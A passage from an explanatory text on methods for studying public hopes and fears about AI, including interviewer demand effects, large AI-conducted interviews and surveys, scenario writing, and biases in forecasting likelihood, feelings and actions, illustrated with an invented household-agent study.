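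The drivers and students also gave reasons. One student praised the "better frame rate" of a video that was identical to the other. Dell and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to believe what they said, though some may just have been convincingly polite. Either way, a detailed and sincere-sounding explanation was poor evidence of a real difference, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on people explaining themselves. This interview followed a script that asked for participants' "honest opinion", so structured questions and requests for honesty are not enough to solve it.

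Other experiments suggest that the effect is not always so strong. De Quidt and others (2018) deliberately changed what participants thought the experimenter wanted and found only modest distortions. The Bangalore interviewers also asked men in the street for a quick choice between two products, one of which belonged to the interviewer. A probe participant with 45 minutes and no rival product to compare has more chance to express mixed feelings. But a probe can still hint at the desired answer in subtler ways, perhaps just by presenting something as new. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) found that a "new" label on devices such as mice and keyboards changed people's preferences more than their performance.

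### When the interviewer works in AI

An employee of an AI company who says "we're developing a household agent" reveals a stake in the product almost as clearly as someone who says "my new player". *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), a report on interviews with 1,250 professionals, lists demand effects as a limitation because participants knew that an AI system was asking them about AI. About 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work, and 35% said it mainly did the tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude use showed 47% and 49%. Some participants may have described the way of working that seemed more respectable, but the two sets of figures also covered different people.

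In the same study, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. This is weak evidence that the interview worked well, because participants were reporting to the company that had built the interviewer.

The bias can also run against AI. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so some people may treat a company's interview as a chance to complain. A researcher known for work on AI risks might also hear more fears, because participants who want to help will guess that the researcher wants to hear them. None of these studies measured that effect, but it means that independence from industry doesn't make an interviewer neutral.

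The best-supported remedy is to separate the interviewer from the thing under discussion. When the interviewer in Dell and colleagues' study no longer claimed a connection to either video, nearly all the preference for the bad one disappeared. They warn that researchers can rarely remove every such link. A company can't hide its name from people who need to know who will hold their answers, but it can hire outside interviewers and keep its designers out of the room.

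The household researcher, who wrote the card, hires someone else to run the interviews. The interviewer begins, "I didn't write this story, and nobody in this study is building the agent in it. Some people like it and some don't." Nobody has tested that exact wording. The interviewer can truthfully say that some people like the story and some don't only because the researcher tried the card on other people first.

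### Order, politeness and not knowing

Fears may sound like minor complaints if people are asked about their hopes first, and hopes may sound naive if the order is reversed. *What do you want from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reports that Anthropic's large interview began with what people had last used AI for, then moved to the magic-wand question and later to concerns. Without a group that answered in the opposite order, nobody can tell how the order affected the results.

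Random order stops the order effect from pushing the whole sample in one direction, though it doesn't remove the effect from any one interview. Dell's team randomised the order of the videos for this reason. Randomising also lets a researcher measure the effect, but with 12 people in each half of the household study, only a very large difference would be noticeable.

Politeness is harder to deal with. A study in Indonesian health centres found that patients held back criticism when government workers asked how satisfied they were. The researchers suggested asking about events and behaviour instead of opinions, but Dell and colleagues, who describe the study, don't report a test of this. It is also hard to ask about events in a future that hasn't happened yet, but the household interviewer can ask about past ones: "When did someone last send a message for you, and what happened?" The message-drafting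 exercise also shows what people do when they might be too polite to object aloud.

A small study of 16 Indian graduate students in the United States tested matching interviewers to participants. Students with an Indian interviewer gave more feedback on a website than those with an American one. The household study could have someone who has lived on a low income interview the eight participants without savings.

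People may also invent an opinion to avoid looking ignorant. The usual remedy is to make "I don't know" an acceptable answer. The Bangalore script similarly let people say that the videos looked the same, and 56 of 200 did, but the other 144 reported a difference that didn't exist. Every participant had the option, so the experiment doesn't show how many more would have invented a difference without it. In the household study, the interviewer says at the start that many people have never thought about agents, and never asks, "Have you heard of them?"

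Asking participants during the debriefing what they think the study is for can reveal some of the remaining problems, but it can't correct them. The invented bus driver replies, "Whether people my age can cope with it." This makes his cheerful answer about finishing his tea harder to interpret, because he may have been showing the interviewer that he could cope. The researcher writes the driver's guess next to that answer in the notes.

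## Running the probe with hundreds or thousands of people

The bus driver's remark about people his age came out because an interviewer had an hour to spend with him. The researcher has to show the card to hundreds of people to find out how many others worry about seeming unable to cope, or share the nurse's objection to the message. Few studies can afford to interview that many people.

Researchers have tried three ways round this. In the studies described here, participants mostly typed their answers.

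| Method | What it keeps of the small interview | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A survey with guided imagination, in which written questions lead each person through an imagined future | A planned order of topics, and answers in people's own words | Follow-up questions |
| Scenario writing, in which each participant writes a short story set in the future | The participant's own characters, setting and reasons | A shared story, so answers are hard to compare, and people who dislike writing |
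| An interview run by an AI system | Follow-up questions that respond to the last answer | Tone of voice, facial expression and a person who might notice distress |

### A future with the technology and one without it

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, led 295 Americans through an online survey about an invented technology. "Tech-X" was much like the chatbots of the time. "Tech-X 10" was a version from five to ten years later, with expert knowledge and a connection to the internet and other devices. The survey had four steps:

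1. Participants said whether each version should exist and listed tasks it could do. They then chose the task they thought it would change most drastically.
2. They imagined AI doing that task and described the benefits, the harm if someone misused it and the harm if it worked badly. They also said who would be most affected and rated the size of each effect.
3. They imagined that AI never did the task, because of a ban or because nobody developed it. They described and rated the harms and benefits of going without.
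4. They decided whether this use of AI should be developed, and said how confident they were and how likely other people were to agree.

Half the participants finished within about 25 minutes. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and aimed for 30 people in each of ten groups defined by age and ethnicity. This gave small ethnic groups more weight than they have in the population, so the overall percentages don't describe the American public.

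In the last step, 83% wanted the use they had chosen to be developed, which isn't surprising, since they had picked it from their own list of things AI could help with. Mun and colleagues also put the five ratings on a common scale and estimated how strongly each was associated with wanting the use developed when the others stayed the same. A negative estimate means that people who gave a higher rating were less likely to want the use developed.

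| What participants rated | Yes-or-no decision | Decision weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of not developing the use | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Benefit of not developing it | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Benefit of developing it | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Harm from misuse | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Harm from poor performance | −0.12 | −0.18 |

The imagined effects of going without the technology were more closely tied to the decision than the imagined effects of having it. But for the yes-or-no decision, the standard errors are about 0.07, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.41 and 0.17 is more convincing.

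The order of the steps may also have contributed, because everyone imagined going without AI just before deciding, so those thoughts were freshest. General attitudes to AI probably mattered too. Among people who rejected their chosen use, 55% also said that Tech-X shouldn't exist, compared with 14% of all participants. Someone who dislikes AI in general will probably see little harm in going without a particular use of it.

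The third step is still worth copying because it brings out things that asking about the technology would miss. Two participants who considered AI-assisted transport both saw that some people would find it harder to get around without it. One wanted it developed because those people would otherwise miss out on "being more independent", while the other didn't because human workers would keep their jobs without it. About a sixth of all participants saw no harm in going without their chosen use, though one pointed out that "we won't know what we are missing out on".

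The household researcher therefore adds, "Suppose no bank ever offered this agent. What, if anything, would you miss, and what would be better?" The nurse answers, "I'd miss it on my day off, when I'm on hold to the surgery." The cleaner says she'd miss nothing.

### What people see before they answer

*Particip-AI* was early work, and its researchers warned that the wording and order of the questions could have affected the answers. Some of them published a follow-up in 2025 on the reasons people give for finding a use of AI acceptable. Three also worked on a 2026 survey that shows how hard it is to keep wording from affecting answers.

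Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 about chatbots and robots that can read a social situation and respond suitably. Participants first read definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and saw pictures of chatbots and robots. The researchers had chosen robots that didn't look like toys and that people in earlier research had rated as competent. On the first question, 89% said they had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent.

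Mathur and colleagues warn that the definitions and images they supplied may have shaped how people understood social intelligence. They reasonably included this material because many people wouldn't otherwise have known what the questions meant. But a person who has just read the definition and looked at a chatbot may connect the two for the first time. Since everyone saw the same material, nobody can say how much lower than 89% the figure would have been without it.

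Participants then rated 12 scenarios in which a chatbot, a robot or a robot under remote human control might suggest a break from work, raise the alarm when an elderly parent falls, give directions in a hospital, or tell a care team that a patient is distressed. They said whether they would seek out each service, whether they would avoid it and whether they were glad it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings for being glad the service existed for others averaged 0.20 higher than ratings for seeking it out, and they were higher in all 12 scenarios.

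The researchers call this a support–adoption gap. Some of it probably reflects need, since people whose parents are healthy or have died have no use for a fall alarm. People can also be glad that others can have what they want without giving anything up themselves. But anyone who used the support figure to forecast demand would badly overestimate it, so it is worth continuing to ask the household participants separately about their own homes and about the country.

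Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, also made other people's opinions part of the survey. They built an interactive website to compare the views of 330 Americans, who matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. Participants first rated their own fear and hope from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. They then clicked on portraits of the listed people to read their views. Finally, they imagined looking back from ten years in the future and answered the question "What do you wish we spent the money on?" by choosing between pairs of aims drawn from those views.

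The public was slightly more hopeful than fearful, by 0.8 points on average. People wrote most often about lost jobs, with 144 mentions, followed by better medicine and other social services, with 74. The prominent figures also talked most about jobs, followed by privacy and irresponsible use. When participants chose between aims, making sure that AI upholds human rights came first, and preventing strict regulation from slowing AI down came last.

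The written answers are better evidence than the choices of what the public had in mind, because people gave them before seeing the portraits. Participants made their choices after reading the views of at least five prominent figures, and every aim they could choose came from that group. The choices show which of the prominent figures' priorities the public shares, but a participant with a different priority could not choose it.

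Moreira and colleagues draw some conclusions that their data can't support. They write that influential people emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention from" an interest in making money, but magazine interviews can't reveal a motive like that. They also found that the public's hopes, such as "doing positive things for mankind", were vaguer than those of prominent figures, who might describe simulations for testing driverless cars in difficult conditions. But *Time*'s journalists had interviewed the prominent figures at length about their own work, while members of the public had at most 350 characters for their answers. The paper also contradicts itself about whether men or women were more hopeful, so its comparisons of subgroups need particular care.

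### Stories written by participants

People can say more in a story. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked Americans on Prolific to write a short fictional story about how personal chatbots might affect people or society. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and events that led to some effect. Participants first read about what chatbots could and couldn't do, then had to write at least 1,000 characters of text and explain in 50 words or more why the effects mattered to them. The task took 45 minutes on average, and the researchers promised a bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

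Of the 135 people who took part, 15 wrote about something other than personal chatbots. The researchers had blocked pasting and asked people not to use AI, but detection software still flagged 16 stories as probably machine-written. When the researchers contacted their writers, 14 didn't dispute it and withdrew. Excluding both groups left 106 stories, some of which described several effects.

| Effect in the story | On individuals | On society |
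|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

Good outcomes were mostly personal, such as losing weight, finding work–life balance or having someone to talk to while depressed. Bad outcomes included loneliness and lost creativity for individuals, and mass unemployment and the spread of false information for society. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people see a lot of value in chatbots for themselves but expect their use to harm society.

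They may be right, but the task could have produced part of this pattern. A story of 1,000 characters of text has room for one or two people and a single event. Showing a chatbot helping a shy man find a partner is much easier in that space than showing it making a country more equal. A bonus for creative stories might also reward drama. A survey question about effects on society would have been a useful check.

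The method is better at finding concerns that a researcher wouldn't have put on a list. One person wrote about chatbots drawing people away from religion, and another about a falling birth rate. Stories from White participants were more likely to include undesirable effects than stories from other participants (59% compared with 44%). The researchers expected the opposite and treat this result as exploratory, because 106 people are too few for a model with nine explanatory factors.

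Later work has moved from collecting stories to using them. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), laypeople used scenarios about AI and the news to propose what governments, companies and others should do about the harms. Barnett and colleagues describe an earlier step in this research, in which language models wrote many versions of a scenario to explore whether a rule in the European Union's AI Act would help. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which extends this work, researchers gave a language model a story set in the United States in 2029 and a policy, such as requiring publishers to provide tools to identify AI-written articles, then had it rewrite the story as if the policy were in force.

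Models can produce thousands of these variations, far more than participants could reasonably be asked to write. But a story from a model isn't evidence of what the public hopes or fears, so it becomes part of a probe only when people read it and respond.

### 80,508 interviews

Claude interviewed its own users in by far the largest study of hopes and fears about AI. For a week in December 2025, a pop-up on Claude.ai invited them to take part. According to Anthropic, the interview took 10 to 15 minutes and was open to people with free or paid personal accounts at least two weeks old. Participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. The largest earlier interview projects Anthropic could find had included about 60,000 people each.

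Claude asked everyone the same set questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. After the magic-wand question about what they wanted from AI, it asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and 81% said it had. Claude then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

Claude also sorted the answers. It assigned each person one main hope, so the shares below, plus the 1% of people who didn't describe a hope, add up to about 100%.

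| Main hope | Share |
|---|---|
| Doing better work by handing over routine tasks | 18.8% |
| Personal growth, wellbeing or health | 13.7% |
| Managing schedules and everyday chores | 13.5% |
| More time for family, friends and leisure | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

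A person could have any number of concerns, and the average was 2.3.

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Weak laws and unclear responsibility | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
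| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
| Loneliness and dependence | 11.2% |
| AI that flatters or agrees too readily | 10.8% |
| Extinction or loss of control over AI | 6.7% |

About 11% of users had no concerns. The study was large enough to compare regions, which would be difficult with an interview study of ordinary size. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of users had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

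Anthropic also found that hopes and fears on the same subject often went together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview might encourage such pairs, but argues that it would then have done so about equally on every subject, and the link was much weaker on some subjects than on others. However, the interview's effect could also vary by subject. Dependence is an obvious answer for someone who has just described AI as a comfort and is then asked what could go against that vision, while someone who wants AI to help start a business may have no equally obvious fear.

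Much of this material is also about the present. Among people who mentioned AI's benefits for learning, 91% had already experienced some. Of those who worried about losing thinking skills, 46% had seen it happen. The interviews are therefore good evidence about life with current chatbots, but weaker as a probe of the future because people had no common scenario or year to respond to.

### Asking only the users

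A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. The interviews are not that precise as a measure of public opinion, because the participants had chosen to use Claude, kept using it and accepted the invitation. This left out people who gave up on AI after a few wrong answers and people who refuse to use it because it took their jobs, and inviting another 80,000 users would have left them out too.

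Anthropic's own product, Claude, asked the questions, sorted the answers and picked out quotations, although people at Anthropic reviewed the quotations before publication. The invitation told users their answers would help improve Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to talk like customers. That may be partly why unreliability ranked first, and why one in nine complained that AI was too restricted. These complaints are useful to a company, but the wider public might rank them lower.

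Anthropic also paid for a survey that did reach non-users. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the answers of 51,993 people aged 16 or over in the United States. The polling company YouGov collected the answers online in November and December 2025 and weighted them to match the population. People chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, then went through a list of 20 harms and rated how worried they were about those that concerned them. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes for 48%, and helping people with disabilities for 36%. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%.

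Most of the difference between 64% and 22% on jobs probably has a cause other than Claude users being more relaxed than the public.

| Who answered | How they answered | Worried about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude users worldwide | In their own words | 22% |
| Claude users in North America | In their own words | 25% |
| Americans who use AI at work every day | From a list | 54% |
| Americans who don't use AI | From a list | 70% |

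Among Americans who saw the same list, daily users were 16 percentage points less worried than people who didn't use AI. Both those daily users and North American Claude users use AI, yet the difference between them is almost 30 points. The comparison is rough because they aren't the same people, but it suggests that being shown a list matters more than using AI. Many people who don't mention jobs in a conversation will still tick "job loss" when they see it.

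Comparing the hopes needs similar care. Curing disease came first in the survey, while fewer than one in ten interviewed users mainly wanted AI to solve large social problems of any kind. But the magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you", which steers people towards their own lives. Who took part better explains why emotional support came up often in the interviews, when therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular hopes in the survey. Perhaps many users had already tried AI for emotional support.

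### How well AI systems interview

None of Anthropic's studies compared Claude with a human interviewer. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers on a small scale. They randomly assigned university students to a typed interview with either an AI system or one of two people with some training in interviewing. The interviews were about a time when the student had needed help with their studies. All the students used the same chat window and knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

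The AI system could only add follow-ups to a fixed set of main questions. On the first day it repeated itself, and in one interview it produced long, irrelevant passages. The researchers revised the system and discarded that day's four AI interviews, which left 41 interviews to analyse.

The interviews took about the same time in both groups, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Students' individual answers tended to be longer with a human interviewer, but that could be due to chance. Only students talking to the AI system skipped questions. Two people rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific they were, without knowing which interviewer had collected them. The researchers found no clear difference, though with so few students the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point. *AInterviewer* (2026),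 which describes the software, gives average ratings of 3.8 for human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI system, but these come from the same experiment, so they aren't a second test.

Conducting the interviews by typing favoured the machine, since typing slows a person down far more than a computer. A human interviewer who could speak might have collected much more. But Guven and colleagues used a small model that ran on their own computers and kept the data private, and the leading models of 2026 would probably ask better questions. The students were also describing something that had happened to them. Helping someone imagine an agent that doesn't exist yet may take a different skill, which the experiment didn't test.

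*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports how 66 respondents felt about such interviews. 65% liked being able to answer at their own pace and 64% found the interview quick, but they had mixed opinions about the absence of a human interviewer. The paper advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive or emotional subjects. This applies to much of the household study, in which people talk about debt, illness and who they can trust with these problems.

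### The household card at scale

For the household study, the researcher keeps the 24 interviews and adds an online survey of 1,000 adults chosen to match the population in age, sex, education and income. Another 100 people who rarely go online answer the same questions by telephone. Everyone gets the same card and first answers "What do you do next?" in their own words. They then answer the questions about hopes, worries and going without the agent, and finally see a list of ten worries taken from the interviews.

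Asking the open question before showing the checklist lets the researcher compare what people write unprompted with what they tick. In the invented results, 12% write about the message to the sister and 51% tick "It might contact people in my name". The researcher reports both figures with the wording that produced each.

The larger sample also lets researchers test whether the card's wording affects people's answers. Half the online group, chosen at random, sees the card with the promise that the bank refunds payments made in error, and the other half sees it without that promise. With 500 people in each half, a difference of more than about six percentage points between the two halves' answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

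Finally, 60 online participants agree to a follow-up interview. An AI system interviews half of them and a person interviews the rest, both by typed chat and using the same list of follow-up questions. The researcher chooses a model from a company that doesn't sell household agents, and tells participants who will read their answers. Anyone who mentions debt or a serious illness to the AI system is offered a phone call from a person.

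## How far reactions to an imagined technology can be trusted

None of the 1,000 people in the online survey or the 24 in the interviews has lived with the agent on the card, so they have to guess how likely it is, how they would feel about it and what they would do. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people make each of these guesses, mostly about events unrelated to AI.

### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

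Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning, although they had learned nothing new about either man from the exercise.

Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge how likely an event is from how easily it comes to mind. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the result they imagined, and they answered no differently from those who only imagined it. This suggests that the effect did not come from students thinking up reasons for the result.

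The effect doesn't appear on every measure. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups predicted similar win-loss records.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from a 1985 article) found that imagining an illness raised people's estimate of the risk if the symptoms were easy to picture and lowered it if they were hard to picture. Among AI scenarios, a breakfast spoiled by a message to one's sister is easy to picture, while an economy run by machines is not, so survey answers about which is more likely would partly reflect which is easier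 to imagine.

The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argues that people who imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and then check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for different evidence, weigh it differently and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that asks people to treat a possibility as real, including a speculative probe, will raise their confidence in it. Imagining the same future repeatedly may add to the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants rated events they had imagined often as more plausible than events they had imagined less often (averages of 2.93 and 2.60).

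The household interview is therefore flawed, because the interviewer waits 33 minutes to ask how likely such agents are, after the participant has spent 25 minutes with the card. But if the question came first, people might leave out fears they had just called unlikely.

The survey is large enough to deal with this. Before showing the card, the researcher asks a random half of the online participants whether most homes will ever have an agent that pays bills without asking. The other half answer the same question after seeing the card. In the invented results, 38% say yes before seeing the card and 49% after. The researcher reports 38% as what people expect and the 11-point difference as an effect of the card.

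Asking interviewees about the opposite outcome may help. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an experiment in which people gave reasons why an event might and might not happen, and the side they considered first influenced their judgement more. They also cite evidence that explaining alternative outcomes makes likelihood judgements less biased. The interviewer therefore asks, "How might it turn out that most homes never have one?" before asking whether most homes will have one.

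Imagination can also improve judgement. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research from 2021 in which people judged the pandemic's risk more accurately when they imagined the consequences and also received facts. Real infection figures were available to give them, but nobody has equivalent figures for household agents in 2036.

### A fuller story can seem likelier than a bare one

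Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by 2036, criminals will trick household agents into emptying thousands of bank accounts. Suppose also that, if they do, there is a 40% chance that the government will ban agents from making payments. The chance of both is the first figure multiplied by the second:

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%

If a fraud has a 30% chance of happening, and a 40% chance of leading to a ban if it does, the story of a fraud followed by a ban has a 12% chance. The story can't be likelier than the fraud alone or a ban alone. A ban could also happen for other reasons, and if those add five percentage points, the total chance of a ban is 17%. But someone asked only about a ban may see no reason for one and answer 5%, while someone who reads about the fraud first may find the whole story believable and give it 20%. Judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone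 is called the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known demonstration concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, about 80–90% of participants in the original research thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters have made the same mistake about world events. In 1982, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the next year at, on average, 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47%.

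The error is real but doesn't always occur. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated an earlier experiment with 1,032 people. One group guessed on average that 10 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another guessed that 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. The same participants also read about James, who had a bohemian childhood. The average guesses for people like him were 18 Republicans and 15 Republican artists, so the error didn't appear.

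The way a question is asked also affects how many people make the error. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites a study in which 70% of people made it when they rated each statement's likelihood from 0 to 100, and another in which 22% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. In the paper's own third experiment, thinking aloud reduced errors about people's characters but not errors about drawing poker chips from a bag. Paying people for correct answers helps only a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, found that it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4.

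A scenario always combines several events or conditions. The household card has a bank that gives every customer an agent, an agent that pays without asking, and a message sent in the customer's name. Each added detail makes that exact future less likely but may make it seem more likely. Researchers should therefore ask about one event at a time, preferably as a number of homes out of 100, and never ask "How likely is this story?"

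Giving participants an official probability wouldn't fully solve the problem. Flugstad and Windschitl had people read a doctor's estimate of the chances for a hypothetical operation. Those given positive reasons for the estimate were more optimistic than those given negative reasons for the same number.

### Predicting a feeling

People often mispredict their own emotions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment that tested this with an AI system. Researchers recruited 601 people online in April 2023 and assigned each to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Each person predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel afterwards, then reported how they did feel. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning lonelier.

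| How people spent the 15 minutes | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Chatting with a person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People who chatted with the AI companion felt clearly less lonely than they had expected. For people who chatted with a human, the difference between expected and actual loneliness was small enough to be due to chance. A probe that only asked people to imagine chatting with the AI would have underestimated how comforting it was to those who used it.

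The researchers suggest that people may have predicted wrongly because they were unfamiliar with AI companions or believed that AI can't really understand anyone. The other rows of the table suggest that this isn't the full explanation, since people were about as wrong about YouTube, which most of them presumably knew well, and those who chatted with an AI they believed was a person were even more wrong. The experiment also lost about half its participants, mostly because they failed a check on what the questions had asked, but the results held when the researchers included those people. The conversations were pleasant and lasted only 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to living with an agent for years.

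The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are impossible to imagine properly beforehand and also change what a person cares about. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested whether people predict their happiness less accurately for such experiences by sorting the studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for life-changing events and 0.70 for ordinary ones, both fairly large. However, only four of the 48 studies concerned life-changing events, and predicting reactions to an invented technology is a different task. The result weakens the case for trusting predictions about AI less than other predictions, but gives no reason to trust them more.

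Researchers also disagree about how badly people predict their own feelings. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies and found overestimates, underestimates and some accurate predictions. In most of the studies they list, people expected to feel worse than they did, whereas errors about good feelings went both ways. If the same holds for AI, people will overestimate the distress they fear more consistently than the pleasure they hope for.

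Part of the error may come from the questions researchers ask. Patel and Urry describe evidence that people predict fairly accurately how they will feel *about* an event, but that their predictions are less accurate when researchers later ask how they feel in general. Someone who has lost an election may be as angry about it as they expected and still be having a nice day. The household interviewer should therefore ask, "How would you feel about that message?" and avoid "How happy would you be, living with this agent?"

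### Predicting an action

The nurse wrote that she would ring her sister before doing anything else. She didn't have to act on that answer, and in real life she might be late for work and not make the call.

Economists have measured this problem most carefully, by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people pay when the sale is real. The difference is called hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, so people who said £13.50 would typically have paid about £10. Some comparisons showed much larger gaps.

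Dividing the household results by 1.35 would be a mistake, because a worry about being spied on can't be checked the way a stated price can be checked against a real payment. The evidence applies best to answers that name an action, such as "I'd pay for that" or "I'd cancel it the same day". Saying such things is probably easier than doing them. This includes refusals, since people may say they would switch off an agent that reads their bank statements and then never find the setting. The evidence applies least to views about rules, such as the nurse's wish to ban agents from writing to relatives, because these aren't predictions of what the person will do.

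Even in a survey, people can answer differently as citizens and as consumers. When asked about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in a crash, people thought as citizens that cars should save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred cars that put the passengers first. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) cite this result from their own earlier work. A study that reported only what people thought as citizens would mislead a car maker about what its customers prefer.

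A probe can also change the behaviour it is used to study. Sherman and colleagues describe an experiment in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely than other homeowners to subscribe when given the chance. Similarly, imagining a household agent for forty-five minutes could make a participant more willing to accept one from the bank.

The exercise with a real message allows a small check of what participants in the household study say against what they do. Before seeing the agent's draft, each participant now answers, "Do you think you'd send it as it is?" In the invented results, 15 of the 24 say yes and 6 send the draft unchanged. The numbers are too small to give a correction factor, but given these results the researcher should not write that most people would let an agent write for them.

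### Three ways the real future can differ

These errors all come from the participants. Rahwan and colleagues add two more threats to prospective validity, which is how well reactions to an imagined technology match later reactions to the real one. They propose "science fiction science", which puts people into controlled simulations of a future technology, varies one feature at a time and measures what they think and do. This method is more experimental than most speculative design, but both face the same three threats.

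1. Participants may not react as future users would.
2. The technology may turn out differently from the researcher's version.
3. Society may have changed by the time the technology arrives.

Rahwan and colleagues use nanotechnology as an example of a wrong guess about the technology. About 20 years ago, survey researchers asked people how comfortable they would be using it to enhance their mental abilities. Nanotechnology hasn't developed in that direction, so even sincere and accurate answers would now predict nothing. Their example of a change in society is the COVID-19 pandemic, which made people more willing to accept care robots. A 2019 survey could have measured attitudes to these robots correctly and still been out of date a year later.

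A larger sample would not reduce any of these threats. The household survey's margin of error covers only how far the answers of 1,000 people might differ from those of the whole country on the day they were asked. If banks eventually offer an agent that drafts messages but never sends them, the 51% who ticked "It might contact people in my name" in the invented survey will have been worrying about a different product from the one offered.

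### From a text to a simulated world

Researchers have the most influence over how participants react. Rahwan and colleagues rank methods for simulating a future by how closely they resemble the real experience.

| Method | Example from Rahwan and colleagues | Household version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A survey question on which risk of nanotechnology matters most | The card |
| Visual aid | The Moral Machine, a website with pictures of crashes in which visitors choose whom a self-driving car should save | A picture of a phone screen listing the night's actions |
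| Virtual or augmented reality | The same choices from inside a simulated driverless car | A virtual kitchen at breakfast time |
| Physical simulation of one situation | A robot boss whose decisions experimenters secretly control | An agent, played by a researcher, that drafts a real message |
| Physical simulation of a whole environment | A station in the desert where crews live as if on Mars | A flat where a family lives with an agent for a week |

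Participants fill gaps in a text themselves, sometimes from science fiction they know, so Rahwan and colleagues recommend giving as much context as possible. This makes people's reactions easier to compare, but research on the conjunction fallacy suggests that the extra detail may also make the imagined future seem more likely. A study that uses detailed descriptions therefore needs to ask about likelihood separately to get a sound estimate of it.

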